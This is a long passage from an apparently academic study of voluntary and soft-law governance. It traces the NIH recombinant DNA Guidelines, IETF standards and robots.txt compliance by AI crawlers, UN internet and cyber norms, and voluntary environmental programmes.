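Every permitted experiment with *E. coli* had a P level and an EK level. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, explains that each barrier was there in case the other failed. The rules called for biological systems that were still scarce or unavailable. By January 1977 NIH had certified only a few EK2 systems, and nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system for approval.

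The Guidelines and the director's explanation of his decision filled 42 pages of the Federal Register. Rules this detailed about a new technique were bound to go out of date quickly, so they could last only if someone updated them.

### Grants, local committees and a national committee

NIH was an odd choice of regulator because it had no legal power to regulate anyone, too few staff to monitor laboratories, and an interest in promoting the research it would supervise. The general counsel of its parent department warned that it could not make "rules" in the legal sense. This limit suited the scientists, who had asked for guidelines because they wanted to avoid the complexities of federal rule-making.

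NIH could, however, set conditions on its own funding. NIH (1976) announced that the Guidelines would take effect on release and govern its own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors. Other federal agencies that funded recombinant DNA research, including the National Science Foundation and the Department of Agriculture, soon adopted the same text, so a university could not avoid the rules simply by finding another federal funder.

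NIH also hoped to influence people it did not fund. Its *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) says that NIH issued the Guidelines before finishing the usual environmental review partly to encourage scientists elsewhere in the United States and abroad to accept them.

Local committees handled most of the daily oversight. Each university had to have an institutional biosafety committee, and most already had one to oversee other hazards. The committee reviewed experiments and checked that the researcher had chosen suitable containment, while NIH kept the power to approve the riskiest work. From 1978, at least two members had to be outsiders who represented the health and environmental interests of the surrounding community. NIH didn't have to pay for an inspectorate, but researchers' own colleagues did much of the checking. The Guidelines also recommended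 that scientists describe their containment procedures when they published their results, which gave readers a chance to notice problems.

The national committee's main job was to keep the text current. At first all its members were scientists. At the committee's suggestion, NIH added a professor of government and a bioethicist in 1976. In 1978, NIH expanded the committee to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about law, public attitudes, the environment or similar subjects.

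The 1978 edition also included a procedure for amending the Guidelines. Anyone could propose a change. NIH had to publish the proposal at least 30 days before a committee meeting, the committee discussed it in public and voted, and a senior NIH official then published a final decision. Talbot, an NIH official writing in 1983, reports that the agency had revised the Guidelines about every three months since the 1978 edition, which is faster than most legislatures could have acted.

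### Congress and Cambridge

Companies that took no federal money could ignore the Guidelines. In 1977 a committee of federal agencies recommended a law to cover private industry, and members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA that year. Some would have stopped all the research until a risk assessment was finished, and others would have required licences for laboratories. More than 100 witnesses testified. According to Johnson's *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982), two major bills got through committee, one in each house, but neither reached a floor vote. Members of Congress disagreed about the details, and scientists lobbied to keep oversight with NIH.

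Some cities acted without waiting for Congress. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to all P3 and P4 research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It appointed a review board whose members included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a former mayor who owned a heating oil business. None of them had known anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead, largely under the NIH Guidelines but with a few extra restrictions. The council adopted the report the following month.

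Cambridge thus turned a federal funding condition into local law. Princeton, Berkeley and several other towns made the Guidelines mandatory too, as did New York State and Maryland. Like the privacy principles, the Guidelines were written into law, although they were longer and more specific. Local politicians had no expertise in the subject, and adopting a detailed text that NIH kept up to date saved them from writing their own.

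### Looser rules, and an attempt to drop the penalties

The evidence soon suggested that the first version was too strict. In June 1977 experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that the K-12 strain was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. The 1978 edition lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted those that seemed least hazardous. In January 1980 NIH lowered the requirements for some work with K-12 and let many researchers who used it notify only their local committee. In July 1981 it exempted research with K-12 and a few other organisms altogether. By Johnson's figures, about 80% of recombinant DNA studies used K-12, so the exemption must have freed most of the field from the rules five years after they began.

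David Baltimore, who had helped write both the 1974 letter and the Asilomar statement, wanted to go further. In April 1981 he and another biologist, Allan Campbell, proposed turning the Guidelines into a voluntary code of good practice, with no penalties for ignoring it. The national committee appointed a working group, which rejected voluntary rules. Susan Gottesman, who chaired the group, proposed a simpler, looser version that would still be mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. The committee backed it in February 1982 by 17 votes to 3, and NIH published it in April.

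### Companies outside NIH funding

Companies without NIH funding still had several reasons to follow the Guidelines. Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare from 1977, instructed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to announce that it would approve products of recombinant DNA only if their makers had followed the Guidelines during development. That was probably a stronger incentive for a drug company than a grant. A company might also have hoped that following the Guidelines would make a new federal law less likely, and in some towns they were already compulsory.

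In January 1980 NIH added a section on voluntary compliance. A company could register its experiments, have NIH check the membership of its biosafety committee, and ask for advice. NIH promised to protect its trade secrets. By 1983, 51 companies had registered committees. Companies also voluntarily asked for permission to exceed the 10-litre limit when they began producing human insulin, growth hormone and interferon. NIH granted it after the national committee reviewed their plans.

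Johnson reports that most industries had decided to comply, but gives no figures. Talbot's count of 51 companies is hard to interpret without knowing how many were doing such research. Registering a committee also shows only that the committee exists. The evidence that firms valued NIH's approval is stronger than the evidence that they obeyed the rules when nobody was checking.

American biosecurity policy still has the same gap. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, calls the government's new screening system for federally funded science workable but wants Congress to extend screening to everyone else.

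### From gene therapy to all biohazards

The national committee eventually lost its place in the Guidelines. It had come to review proposals for transferring genes into human patients, and NIH (2018) proposed ending that review and removing all references to the committee, including those to its role in biosafety. NIH acted on the proposal in 2019. The Guidelines continued without the committee, and NIH (2024) added requirements for laboratory research on gene drive organisms, which scientists modify so that a chosen trait spreads through a population faster than normal inheritance would allow. NIH had published its plans in August 2023 and taken public comments before finishing the revision.

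The committee had been most useful when the hazards were unfamiliar and the guidelines needed constant changes. By 2019 NIH's own staff could maintain them. The guidelines' survival therefore depended on some permanent organisation having the job of revising them, with or without an expert committee.

In September 2025 NIH began an effort to modernise its biosafety rules as a whole (NIH 2025). It held six regional listening sessions and received more than 200 comments through these sessions and an online portal, according to its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page. On 19 August 2026 it published a draft policy that would replace the NIH Guidelines. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to cover every kind of biological hazard to human health, including unmodified natural pathogens.

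NIH (2026) also issued a comparison of the two texts. The main differences are these:

| Subject | Current Guidelines | August 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Research covered | Recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA | All biohazards to human health, but no longer genetically modified plants |
| Funding condition | Applies to NIH-supported institutions | Stays |
| Local committees | Institutions register them with NIH and update the details every year | Stay, but institutions give NIH a written assurance lasting up to four years |
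| Low-risk experiments | The whole committee must review them if they need approval | One member or a small group may approve some of them |
| Lowering containment | Always needs NIH approval | Local committees may decide for less dangerous agents |
| Accident reports | Public on request | Institutions must post them online |

Many of the oldest parts would survive. Researchers would still match containment to risk, using four levels of laboratory. Local committees would still need at least two outside members to represent the surrounding community, a requirement worded almost the same as Talbot's description of the 1978 rule. NIH could still end a grant if an institution broke the rules, and it would still encourage people outside its control to follow them voluntarily. The exclusive focus on recombinant DNA, the original reason for the Guidelines, would disappear.

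The comment period ended on 19 October 2026. NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026) had scheduled the final policy for the autumn, but no final version seems to have appeared by early December. The policy would take effect six months after publication, so the 1976 Guidelines, as amended, remain in force for now. If the draft becomes final, it will replace the Guidelines after about 50 years. They would no longer count as a surviving text, but judged by uptake they would be very successful, because the new policy would apply their main methods to a much larger field.

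### Are rules attached to grants still soft law?

Grant conditions fit Marchant's definition of soft law, but the NIH Guidelines fit it less well because the funder was a government agency that had also written them. A university that broke the rules could lose federal money, a more serious threat to a research university than many fines.

The Guidelines were a binding condition for a university with an NIH grant, a local ordinance for a private laboratory in Cambridge, and advice for a company in a town with no such ordinance. Only that last company was comparable to a signer of a voluntary pledge, and the evidence on such companies is the weakest part of the record. The long life of the Guidelines is therefore better evidence that advisory wording lasts when funding depends on compliance than that voluntary promises last.

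The 1974 pause is better evidence about promises, because scientists observed it without any grant condition. But written rules soon replaced it, and it probably would not have lasted ten years, since Fredrickson was already hearing in 1976 that researchers were "close to mutiny" while they waited for the Guidelines.

### Good design or harmless bacteria?

A less flattering explanation is that the Guidelines lasted because the danger never appeared. Talbot wrote that after ten years, and millions of recombinant clones in thousands of laboratories, nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard. Each new edition could therefore relax the requirements on researchers, and people rarely campaign against rules that keep getting easier to follow. Cate's complaint that privacy principles survived by shrinking fits the first years of the NIH Guidelines quite well.

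NIH, however, paid for experiments to test the risks, published its plans for them and explained in public why it was lowering each requirement. The weakness of this arrangement was that many of the people weighing the evidence were biologists who stood to gain from looser rules. Their conclusion has held up well, but that does not show the arrangement would work for a technology that turns out to be dangerous.

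Harmlessness cannot be the whole explanation, because the national committee rejected Baltimore and Campbell's proposal to remove the penalties and kept the rules mandatory by a large majority. It did so even though most research was exempt by the summer of 1981, the fears of 1974 looked exaggerated, and Baltimore was a distinguished scientist who had helped to start the process. Perhaps its members thought some risks remained, or that the public would not trust a voluntary code, and a standing committee may also be reluctant to make itself less important.

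The United States probably managed without a statute because recombinant DNA research proved harmless. In March 1973 smallpox infected a technician at a London laboratory and spread to other people, two of whom died. Britain later gave its Health and Safety Commission legal power to enforce its recombinant DNA rules in industrial, government and university laboratories. The two countries differed in other ways, so the outbreak may not explain why Britain gave its rules legal force. Still, one death from an escaped recombinant organism in 1977 could easily have led Congress to pass a bill.

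The guidelines' design also helped them last, because NIH could revise the text itself. If Congress had written the 1976 containment levels into a statute, it would have had to amend the law almost immediately after the Falmouth workshop. When the risks looked lower than first feared, NIH cut requirements, and it later used the same procedure to tighten the rules by adding gene drives.

The European Molecular Biology Organization, a scientists' association, had an advisory committee similar to NIH's, but it worked only from 1975 to 1980, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. It may have had little left to do because European governments largely converged on the British standards. NIH's committee had guidelines to maintain and a funder that would enforce them.

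### Ethics, weapons and the public

The organisers of Asilomar kept the agenda narrow. Baltimore told the participants at the start that they would discuss laboratory hazards, not whether anyone should do the research at all or how to stop people from using it to make weapons. One session covered law and ethics. The organisers invited Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard microbiologist who belonged to the radical group Science for the People, but he could not come. They turned down the younger member he suggested in his place because they wanted senior scientists.

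Critics at the time thought this left out the most important questions. Some asked whether society needed the technology when better diets, for example, could prevent some diabetes without new sources of insulin. Others objected on religious or ecological grounds to altering the course of evolution. Weapons came up again in June 1982, when the national committee decided not to ban the use of recombinant DNA for biological warfare. Its members reasoned that the 1972 international convention already covered such work. That was legally sensible, although an explicit ban would have had almost no downside for NIH.

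The narrow agenda also helped the scientists agree. Kirby's privacy experts likewise finished their guidelines by leaving their disputes to national law. But others later took up the questions the scientists had left out. The people of Cambridge held their own debate a year later, and European governments eventually restricted genetically modified food for reasons that had little to do with laboratory containment. Peterson thinks the Asilomar model suits the assessment of unfamiliar risks but is a poor way to decide whether society should use a technology. That seems right, and many of the participants acknowledged the second point themselves.

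J. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of science at Arizona State University, argues that the real legacy of Asilomar is the idea that scientists should govern themselves. He says people remember the conference as proof that experts can foresee and deal with a new technology's problems, and that lawmakers, who always lag behind, should wait for experts to tell them what needs attention. This view gives scientists the power to decide which questions count as serious.

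The lobbying against the 1977 bills supports Hurlbut, as does the fact that scientists wrote every early draft of the rules. But "self-regulation" describes the conference better than what followed. A government agency supplied the penalty, held public hearings, and by 1978 had put non-scientists on both the national and the local committees. Later groups have mostly copied the conference, which is much easier to reproduce than a funding agency with a permanent staff. Climate researchers met at Asilomar in 2010 to discuss geoengineering, and AI researchers wrote the Asilomar AI Principles there in 2017.

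Some commentators whom Peterson cites think the approach could work again in a truly new field with few researchers and no commercial applications yet. Berg expressed similar doubts in a 2008 *Nature* article. He pointed out that most recombinant DNA researchers in the 1970s worked for public institutions and could speak freely, whereas many biologists now worked for companies. He also thought that disputes over subjects such as embryonic stem cells involved moral conflicts that no conference could settle. He advised scientists in publicly funded institutions to work out rules with the public as early as possible, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field.

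## Rules that benefit those who follow them: internet protocols and governance

NIH could enforce its Guidelines by withholding grants. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the volunteer organisation that writes most of the internet's technical standards, has nothing to withhold, employs no inspectors and has no legal power. Yet some of its standards have lasted well. The 1981 specification of TCP, the protocol that makes sure data arrive complete and in order, stayed in force until the IETF published an updated version in 2022.

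Some internet rules need no enforcement because every network gains by following them as long as the others do. This is the usual explanation for why internet rules last, but it does not apply to some others that look very similar as written.

### Coordination problems and prisoner's dilemmas

Suppose two networks, East and West, must each choose a protocol for exchanging data. Each cell gives East's benefit first and then West's, using invented numbers.

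| | West uses protocol A | West uses protocol B |
|---|---|---|
| **East uses protocol A** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **East uses protocol B** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If West uses A, East gets 3 by using it too and 0 by using B. West faces the same choice, so once both use A, neither gains by switching. Game theorists call this a coordination problem. The same incentive can also keep a poor rule in use. If both networks already use B, neither can gain by switching alone, even though both would do better with A.

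Suppose two companies crawl the same small website, each using a program that automatically collects the site's pages. They have agreed to crawl slowly so that the server does not crash.

| | Company Y crawls slowly | Company Y crawls fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Company X crawls slowly** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Company X crawls fast** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

X gets one more point by crawling fast, whatever Y does: 4 instead of 3 if Y keeps the agreement, and 1 instead of 0 if Y breaks it. The same is true for Y, so both crawl fast, the server keeps crashing, and each gets 1 point when it could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise alone does not solve it.

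Repetition can give companies a reason to keep the agreement. Suppose they meet repeatedly, and each crawls slowly only until the other cheats. A company that cheats gets 4 once and then 1 in every later round, while a company that keeps its word gets 3 every time. If *p* is the probability that another round follows, keeping the agreement is worth 3/(1 − *p*) on average and cheating is worth 4 + *p*/(1 − *p*). A company therefore does at least as well by keeping the agreement whenever *p* is at least one third. This only works if each company can see what the other did, has some way to respond, and expects to need the other in future.

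### How the IETF makes a standard

The IETF publishes its standards in a series called Requests for Comments (RFCs), which began in 1969 and now has more than 9,000 documents. Anyone can post a proposal, known as an Internet-Draft, which expires after six months unless somebody updates it. If there is enough interest, a working group adopts the draft and discusses it by email and at meetings open to anyone. When the chairs think the text is ready, they issue a last call for objections. If the draft passes, it goes to the whole IETF for another last call, and then to a panel of senior engineers who can approve it or send it back. The text of a published RFC never changes. To revise a standard, the IETF publishes a new RFC and marks the old one as obsolete.

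IETF working groups decide by rough consensus rather than by vote, partly because the IETF has no formal membership and so no list of voters. The chairs judge whether the group has properly dealt with each objection. Five people can therefore hold up a draft that a hundred others like if nobody has answered their serious technical objection. An objection that the group has already considered and answered may not stop a draft, even if a hundred people repeat it.

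A specification can become a full Internet Standard only after at least two independent teams have built versions that work together and the technology is in wide use. These standards have therefore already succeeded in practice. Judging the IETF by them alone makes its record look better than it would if we counted every draft, since many RFCs have few users or none.

The first table describes the core protocols well. Suppose an operator ignored the Internet Protocol, which specifies how computers address and label the data they send. Its neighbours' equipment could not read the labels and would discard the data. The operator would lose contact with the rest of the internet, even though nobody had decided to punish it.

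Another IETF recommendation shows how much compliance depends on who benefits. Attackers often send data with a forged return address, either to hide or to make other computers flood a victim with replies. In 2000 the IETF recommended that networks check outgoing data and discard anything with a forged address. The check takes the operator some effort, but it mostly benefits strangers on other networks, and an operator that skips it stays connected. More than 25 years later, researchers still find networks that let forged addresses out. The recommendation came from the same organisation, through the same kind of process, as standards that nearly everyone follows, so neither the IETF's reputation nor its procedure can be enough to secure compliance.

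Coordination also slows improvements. The IETF designed a replacement for the internet's addressing system in the 1990s because the old one was running out of addresses. Each network had little to gain by moving before the others, and a large part of the internet still depends on the old system.

### Postel's principle and its critics

Jon Postel edited the early RFCs, including the 1981 specification of TCP. In that specification, he advised programmers to make their programs follow the specification strictly when sending messages but try to make sense of faulty messages from others. *The Harmful Consequences of the Robustness Principle* (Thomson, 2018) quotes the advice as "Be liberal in what you accept, and conservative in what you send". Programmers followed it for decades. It helped early networks to connect when specifications were ambiguous and most software had bugs.

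Tolerating errors caused a problem that took longer to appear. Suppose a popular program leaves out something that the specification requires. Tolerant receivers fill in what is missing, so the program's developers never notice the error. Other people copy the faulty format because it works. Anyone who later writes a new receiver from the specification finds that it fails on a good deal of real traffic, and has to copy the existing receivers' workarounds as well. Web browsers had this problem with faulty web pages until the HTML standard defined in detail how browsers should handle the errors.

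Each programmer still had good reason to be tolerant. If one browser refuses to display a badly written page and another shows it, users will blame the strict browser and switch. Tolerance is a little like crawling fast in the second table, because it helps the individual program but gradually makes the shared system worse.

Martin Thomson, then at the browser maker Mozilla, accepted that Postel's principle helps systems work together but argued, in a draft whose file name included "postel-was-wrong", that it can do damage in the long term. Five years later the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that advises the IETF, published a revised version under a milder title as RFC 9413. *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023) recommends active maintenance, in which people keep correcting both the specification and the software so that ambiguity shrinks over time. This needs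 an organisation that is still willing to revise the text, much as the DNA guidelines did. Postel's principle lasted in the strongest sense, since people followed it in practice for decades, but it still turned out to be partly bad advice.

### robots.txt before AI

In 1994, automated crawlers were overwhelming webmaster Martijn Koster's website. According to *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*, he came up with the idea of robots.txt, other webmasters helped develop it, and search engines adopted it. A site owner puts a simple text file at a standard address. One line names a crawler, or all crawlers, and further lines list the parts of the site it should avoid. The crawler is supposed to read this file before collecting anything else.

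The robots.txt convention worked for more than 20 years without approval from a standards body. In 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the IETF published it as RFC 9309. Standardisation made the format more precise, but compliance remained voluntary. The IETF's *Robots Exclusion Protocol* describes rules that crawlers "are requested to honor" and adds that the rules "are not a form of access authorization".

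A crawler that ignores robots.txt still receives the pages, unlike a network that ignores the Internet Protocol. Search engines obeyed the file partly because it often saved them work by steering them away from duplicate pages and endless automatically generated ones. They also needed website owners to keep letting them in, and the owners wanted the visitors that search engines sent. An owner who caught a search engine ignoring the file could block its addresses, and would probably complain in public. Since both sides expected to deal with each other for years, the arrangement was closer to the repeated version of the second table than to the first.

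Search engines also lost little by obeying robots.txt, because most owners wanted people to find their sites and excluded little that a search engine valued. An organization that crawled the web for another purpose could still decide that the file did not suit it. In 2017 the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that preserves old web pages, announced that it had stopped following robots.txt on American government and military sites and was considering ignoring it more widely. It argued that owners wrote these files for search engines, without archives in mind.

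### Copying without sending visitors

AI developers copy very large numbers of web pages to train models, and their chatbots fetch individual pages to answer users' questions. Neither use sends the site many readers. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center study in which Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary only 1% of the time. It also reports that fetches triggered by questions to AI assistants grew more than 15-fold during 2025 on the network of Cloudflare, which delivers and protects a large share of the world's websites.

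Website owners responded by adding more restrictions. *terms.txt* (2026) describes an audit of the web pages in several AI training collections. In April 2023, almost none of the text came from sites whose robots.txt restricted AI crawlers. A year later, restrictions covered more than 5% of it, and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites. Obeying robots.txt now meant giving up material that AI developers particularly wanted.

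Owners could not easily threaten to withdraw either. A training crawler may need a page only once, and it sends the owner no steady stream of visitors to lose or bargain over. More than a third of the crawler requests cited in *terms.txt* came from bots with several purposes, so an owner who blocks one to prevent training may also disappear from a search service. Researchers at Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School estimated that news publishers who blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks, according to PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026).

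Few ordinary website owners seem to have chosen whether to opt out of AI training. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) reports a crawl of about 3.4 million websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026. The share of sites that opted out ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic, and nearly all of them did so through robots.txt. In the Czech and Slovak lists, more than 70% of the opt-outs came from defaults set by web platforms and hosting companies. When a platform made opting out the default, 60% to 95% of its sites kept the setting, but when owners had to switch it on themselves, at most 2.1% did.

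Lawenda also found a bias similar to that of studying only surviving texts. He took his lists of websites mainly from Common Crawl, a free web archive that AI developers use for training, so the lists omit sites that block Common Crawl's crawler. When he drew a random sample from the official Slovak register of domain names, he found that the Common Crawl list missed about a third of the Slovak opt-outs.

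### Do AI crawlers obey?

The best-known AI training crawlers mostly obeyed robots.txt when tested. For *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), researchers set up websites and recorded which visiting crawlers followed the file. Seven did, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Apple and Meta. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's parent company ByteDance, read the file but ignored it. The researchers also tested 23 third-party crawlers, of which only one obeyed the file and 20 never requested it. The companies that obeyed were large and easy to identify. They had reputations to protect, and many publishers were ready to sue them, whereas hardly anyone would notice what an obscure crawler did.

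Later measurements look worse, but they come largely from TollBit, a company that sells publishers tools to monitor AI bots and charge them for access. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* reports that 13.26% of AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024. According to Digiday, TollBit's figure for the last quarter of 2025 was 30% of AI bot scrapes. PPC Land reports that about 15% of identified page fetchers reached forbidden pages on European sites in the first half of 2026. That figure covers one kind of bot on one continent, so it does not show that compliance improved.

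Publishers probably did experience the rise during 2025, but it doesn't necessarily mean that any particular bot became less compliant. TollBit counts every request for a forbidden page as a bypass, whether or not the bot's operator has promised to follow the file. If more site owners forbid a bot that has never followed the file, the rate goes up even though the bot's behavior hasn't changed. Growth in live fetching would also raise the rate, because several companies no longer apply the file to it.

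PPC Land reports that in December 2025 OpenAI removed a statement about following robots.txt from its description of ChatGPT-User, the bot that fetches a page when a user asks a question. OpenAI says the rules may not apply because a person started the request. Perplexity takes the same view, and Google adopted a similar one for its user-triggered fetchers in March 2026. Anthropic says all of its bots follow robots.txt.

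Chen and colleagues tested these policies between September and November 2026. They set up two websites, asked AI models questions about particular pages through the companies' programming interfaces, and logged every request. Each web address carried a tag showing which service they had asked, so they could trace requests even from disguised bots. Anthropic's fetcher had read robots.txt within the previous hour for 99.9% of its page requests. OpenAI's fetcher never requested the file, and neither did any traffic that the researchers could trace to xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok. xAI's requests looked like those of ordinary browsers and came from more than a thousand networks, with a median of six per question. Both test sites allowed all crawlers, so no bot broke a rule, but a bot that never reads the file could comply with a restriction only by chance.

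OpenAI's argument has some force. RFC 9309 was written for crawlers that follow links across the web to build an index, and a program that opens one page for one person resembles a browser. However, Chen and colleagues also found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI keep the pages they fetch and use them to answer other people's questions, which an ordinary browser does not do. No committee has authority to decide which reading is right, so each company interprets the rule for itself. Several have chosen the more convenient reading, as we would expect from Abbott and colleagues' account of delegation.

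Even if a crawler obeys a site's instructions, the site's contents may still appear in AI answers. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, built 20 websites that showed slightly different facts to each visiting bot. If a chatbot later repeated a fact shown only to Google's crawler, the researchers could tell that it had used material Google collected. They then took ten of the sites offline and added a robots.txt file forbidding all bots to the other ten. Of 18 chatbots, 12 kept giving information from both groups. Only one, Duck.ai, stopped completely in both cases.

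This shows that the file gives an owner little control over copies that already exist. It does not show that the 12 broke the rules, because bots had collected the material before the researchers forbade it. Ten of the chatbots also used material collected by a search engine's crawler. Claude's answers, for example, drew on pages from the search engine Brave. An owner who wanted to stay out of such answers might have to leave the search engine as well.

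Some website owners have therefore stopped relying on requests. In September 2026 Cloudflare began blocking training crawlers and live AI fetchers by default on newly registered sites' pages that carry advertisements. PPC Land reports that more than 20% of web domains use Cloudflare, which called losing trusted status on its network "a deterrent with teeth". A private company enforces this sanction, and it works only against bots that Cloudflare can recognise. A fetcher that looks like a browser and comes from many ordinary networks is much harder to stop.

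The law has also begun to support robots.txt, just as voluntary compliance with it is becoming less consistent. EU copyright law lets people mine lawfully accessible web pages for data unless the rights holder has reserved that use in a machine-readable form. As Lawenda explains, the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to identify and respect these reservations, most of which are lines in robots.txt.

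### The attempt to write a better signal

The old format lets an owner forbid a named crawler, but it has no standard way to express other distinctions publishers now care about, such as letting anyone index a page but nobody train a model on it. The IETF therefore set up a working group on AI preferences to define a common vocabulary and a way to attach it to web content. At a meeting in early 2026, the chairs repeated that the group was not creating any means of enforcement, according to IETF notes. The new signal would depend on the goodwill of the companies receiving it, as did Do Not Track, an earlier browser signal that asked websites not to track their visitors.

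The group has found even the vocabulary difficult. A last call on its main drafts did not produce consensus, so the chairs proposed a smaller first version without the most disputed terms. Minutes from the IETF (2026) record a complaint that the group made progress at special meetings but very little between them. The group had planned to finish both main documents by August 2026, but the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page shows that the draft on attaching preferences to web pages had expired by July. In August, Keller and Thomson (2026) published a new version of the vocabulary, *AI Preference Vocabulary*, but warned that it did not reflect the group's consensus.

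Slow progress is normal at the IETF, so this may still succeed. But the group has a harder task than the engineers who wrote the core protocols. Those engineers often disagreed bitterly about the design, but they all wanted computers to connect, and all would have lost if they had agreed on nothing. A publisher who wants to forbid training and a developer who wants to train on everything want opposite results, and the developer may be happy if no standard appears.

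### Who should govern the internet?

Multistakeholder governance is the principle that governments, companies, civil society and technical experts should run the internet together. Governments officially defined it in the Tunis Agenda, which they adopted in 2005 at the end of a UN summit on the information society. Many of them objected to the US government's oversight of ICANN, the non-profit corporation that coordinates the central directory of domain names. The governments could not agree on a replacement, so they asked the UN to create the Internet Governance Forum, where all sides could discuss policy but not decide it.

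The principle has lasted for two decades. In December, governments concluded a 20-year review of the summit with the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025). They repeated the Tunis definition and agreed that internet governance "must continue to be global and multi-stakeholder in nature". They also made the Forum, which had depended on temporary mandates, a permanent part of the UN. More than 170 national, regional and youth forums have formed around it.

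Governments adopted the document by consensus. CircleID's *WSIS+20 a small light of hope in a darkening political landscape* notes that several stated reservations, but nobody asked for a vote. Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* reports tension between supporters of the multistakeholder model and governments more concerned with state sovereignty. Late in the process, negotiators disagreed about whether to create a separate section of the Forum for governments. According to Global Partners Digital (2025), they settled on a dialogue among governments in which everyone else could also take part.

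The principle has typically survived through compromises like this one. Under the Tunis definition, each group takes part in its "respective roles", but the Tunis Agenda also recognises that policy authority over the internet is the sovereign right of states. Governments can therefore cite the text to support including engineers and charities, or to support taking the decisions themselves. As with Kirby's privacy guidelines, vague wording let people sign without settling their disagreement.

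Coordination explains why networks share ICANN's central directory. Every network gains by using the same directory as everyone else, and a country that set up its own would risk cutting its citizens off from many websites. But networks would still gain from sharing the directory if a UN agency ran it, so coordination doesn't explain how it is decided who is in charge. That arrangement depends on politics, inertia and the lack of an alternative that enough governments would accept.

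Compliance is hard to judge when a principle forbids so little. One of the 2025 document's more specific requests is that states not shut down the internet. India, which joined the consensus, has ordered many regional shutdowns over the past decade. A government that does this may gain control during a protest or an exam, while other countries lose almost nothing and so have little reason to retaliate.

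### Eleven norms for states in cyberspace

In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. For example, a state should not knowingly let others use its territory for unlawful cyber activity, and it should not attack another country's computer emergency teams. The best-known norm is that a state should not carry out or support cyber activity that violates its obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure such as power grids. That December the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the experts' report.

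That same month, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. In 2020, American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this attack and several others, including NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine in 2017 and did an estimated 10 billion dollars of damage worldwide. Russia denied involvement. American agencies have also accused Chinese state hackers of hiding inside the networks of American infrastructure operators so that they could disrupt them in a crisis. China denies this, and gaining access alone may not count as damage under the norm.

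States have nevertheless kept reaffirming the norms. A working group open to all UN members endorsed the norms by consensus in 2021, and its successor did so again in July 2025.

The infrastructure norm has the structure of the second table. A state that can secretly damage an enemy's power grid may gain an advantage whether or not the enemy shows restraint. Repetition helps less here than between websites and search engines, because the victim may need months to identify the attacker, cannot always publish its evidence, and may hesitate to retaliate against a nuclear power. States have other reasons for restraint, such as fear of escalation. The known breaches do not prove that the norm is useless, because it may have prevented other attacks, which nobody can measure.

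Some of the other ten are easier to follow. One is that states should protect their own critical infrastructure, which is already in their interest. Another is that they should encourage people to report security flaws responsibly, but intelligence agencies may prefer to keep a flaw secret and use it. Treating the eleven as a single framework hides these differences, and a government can sincerely claim to support the framework while breaking the one norm that would require it to give something up.

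In July 2025 states also agreed to create a permanent UN mechanism for discussing cyber security, including the norms. The mechanism is something like the standing committee for the DNA guidelines, but it gives no grants that it could withdraw from a state that breaks the norms.

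## Monitoring, sanctions and the threat of law: studies of many voluntary programmes

Voluntary environmental programmes are easier to evaluate than the privacy principles or the DNA guidelines, because researchers can compare members with similar companies that stayed out. Many American companies joined such programmes from the late 1980s, and larger factories in both groups had to report their toxic emissions to the government. Scholars have used these records to test whether members behave better than non-members, and whether checking on members makes a difference.

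### Programmes as clubs

Much of this research treats a voluntary programme as a club. Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), explain that the main cost of joining is usually the work of meeting the standards rather than a fee. In return, a company gets a better reputation with customers, neighbours and inspectors. Van 't Veld and Kotchen (2010), in *Green Clubs*, call this reputation non-rival but excludable, meaning that every member can benefit from it without using it up, but outsiders can't. Everyone benefits from cleaner air, including companies that did nothing for it, so a selfish company's reason to join is the reputation.

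Outsiders can't easily see what happens inside a factory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that membership is worth 3 to any company. Meeting the standards costs a dirty company 5 but a clean company only 1, because it already does most of what they require. If nobody checks, the dirty company can join, do nothing and gain 3. The club then attracts the members it least wants, which economists call adverse selection. A clean company can also stop trying once it belongs, which they call moral hazard. As customers learn that membership means little, its value drops, and if it drops below 1, even clean companies have no reason to meet the standards.

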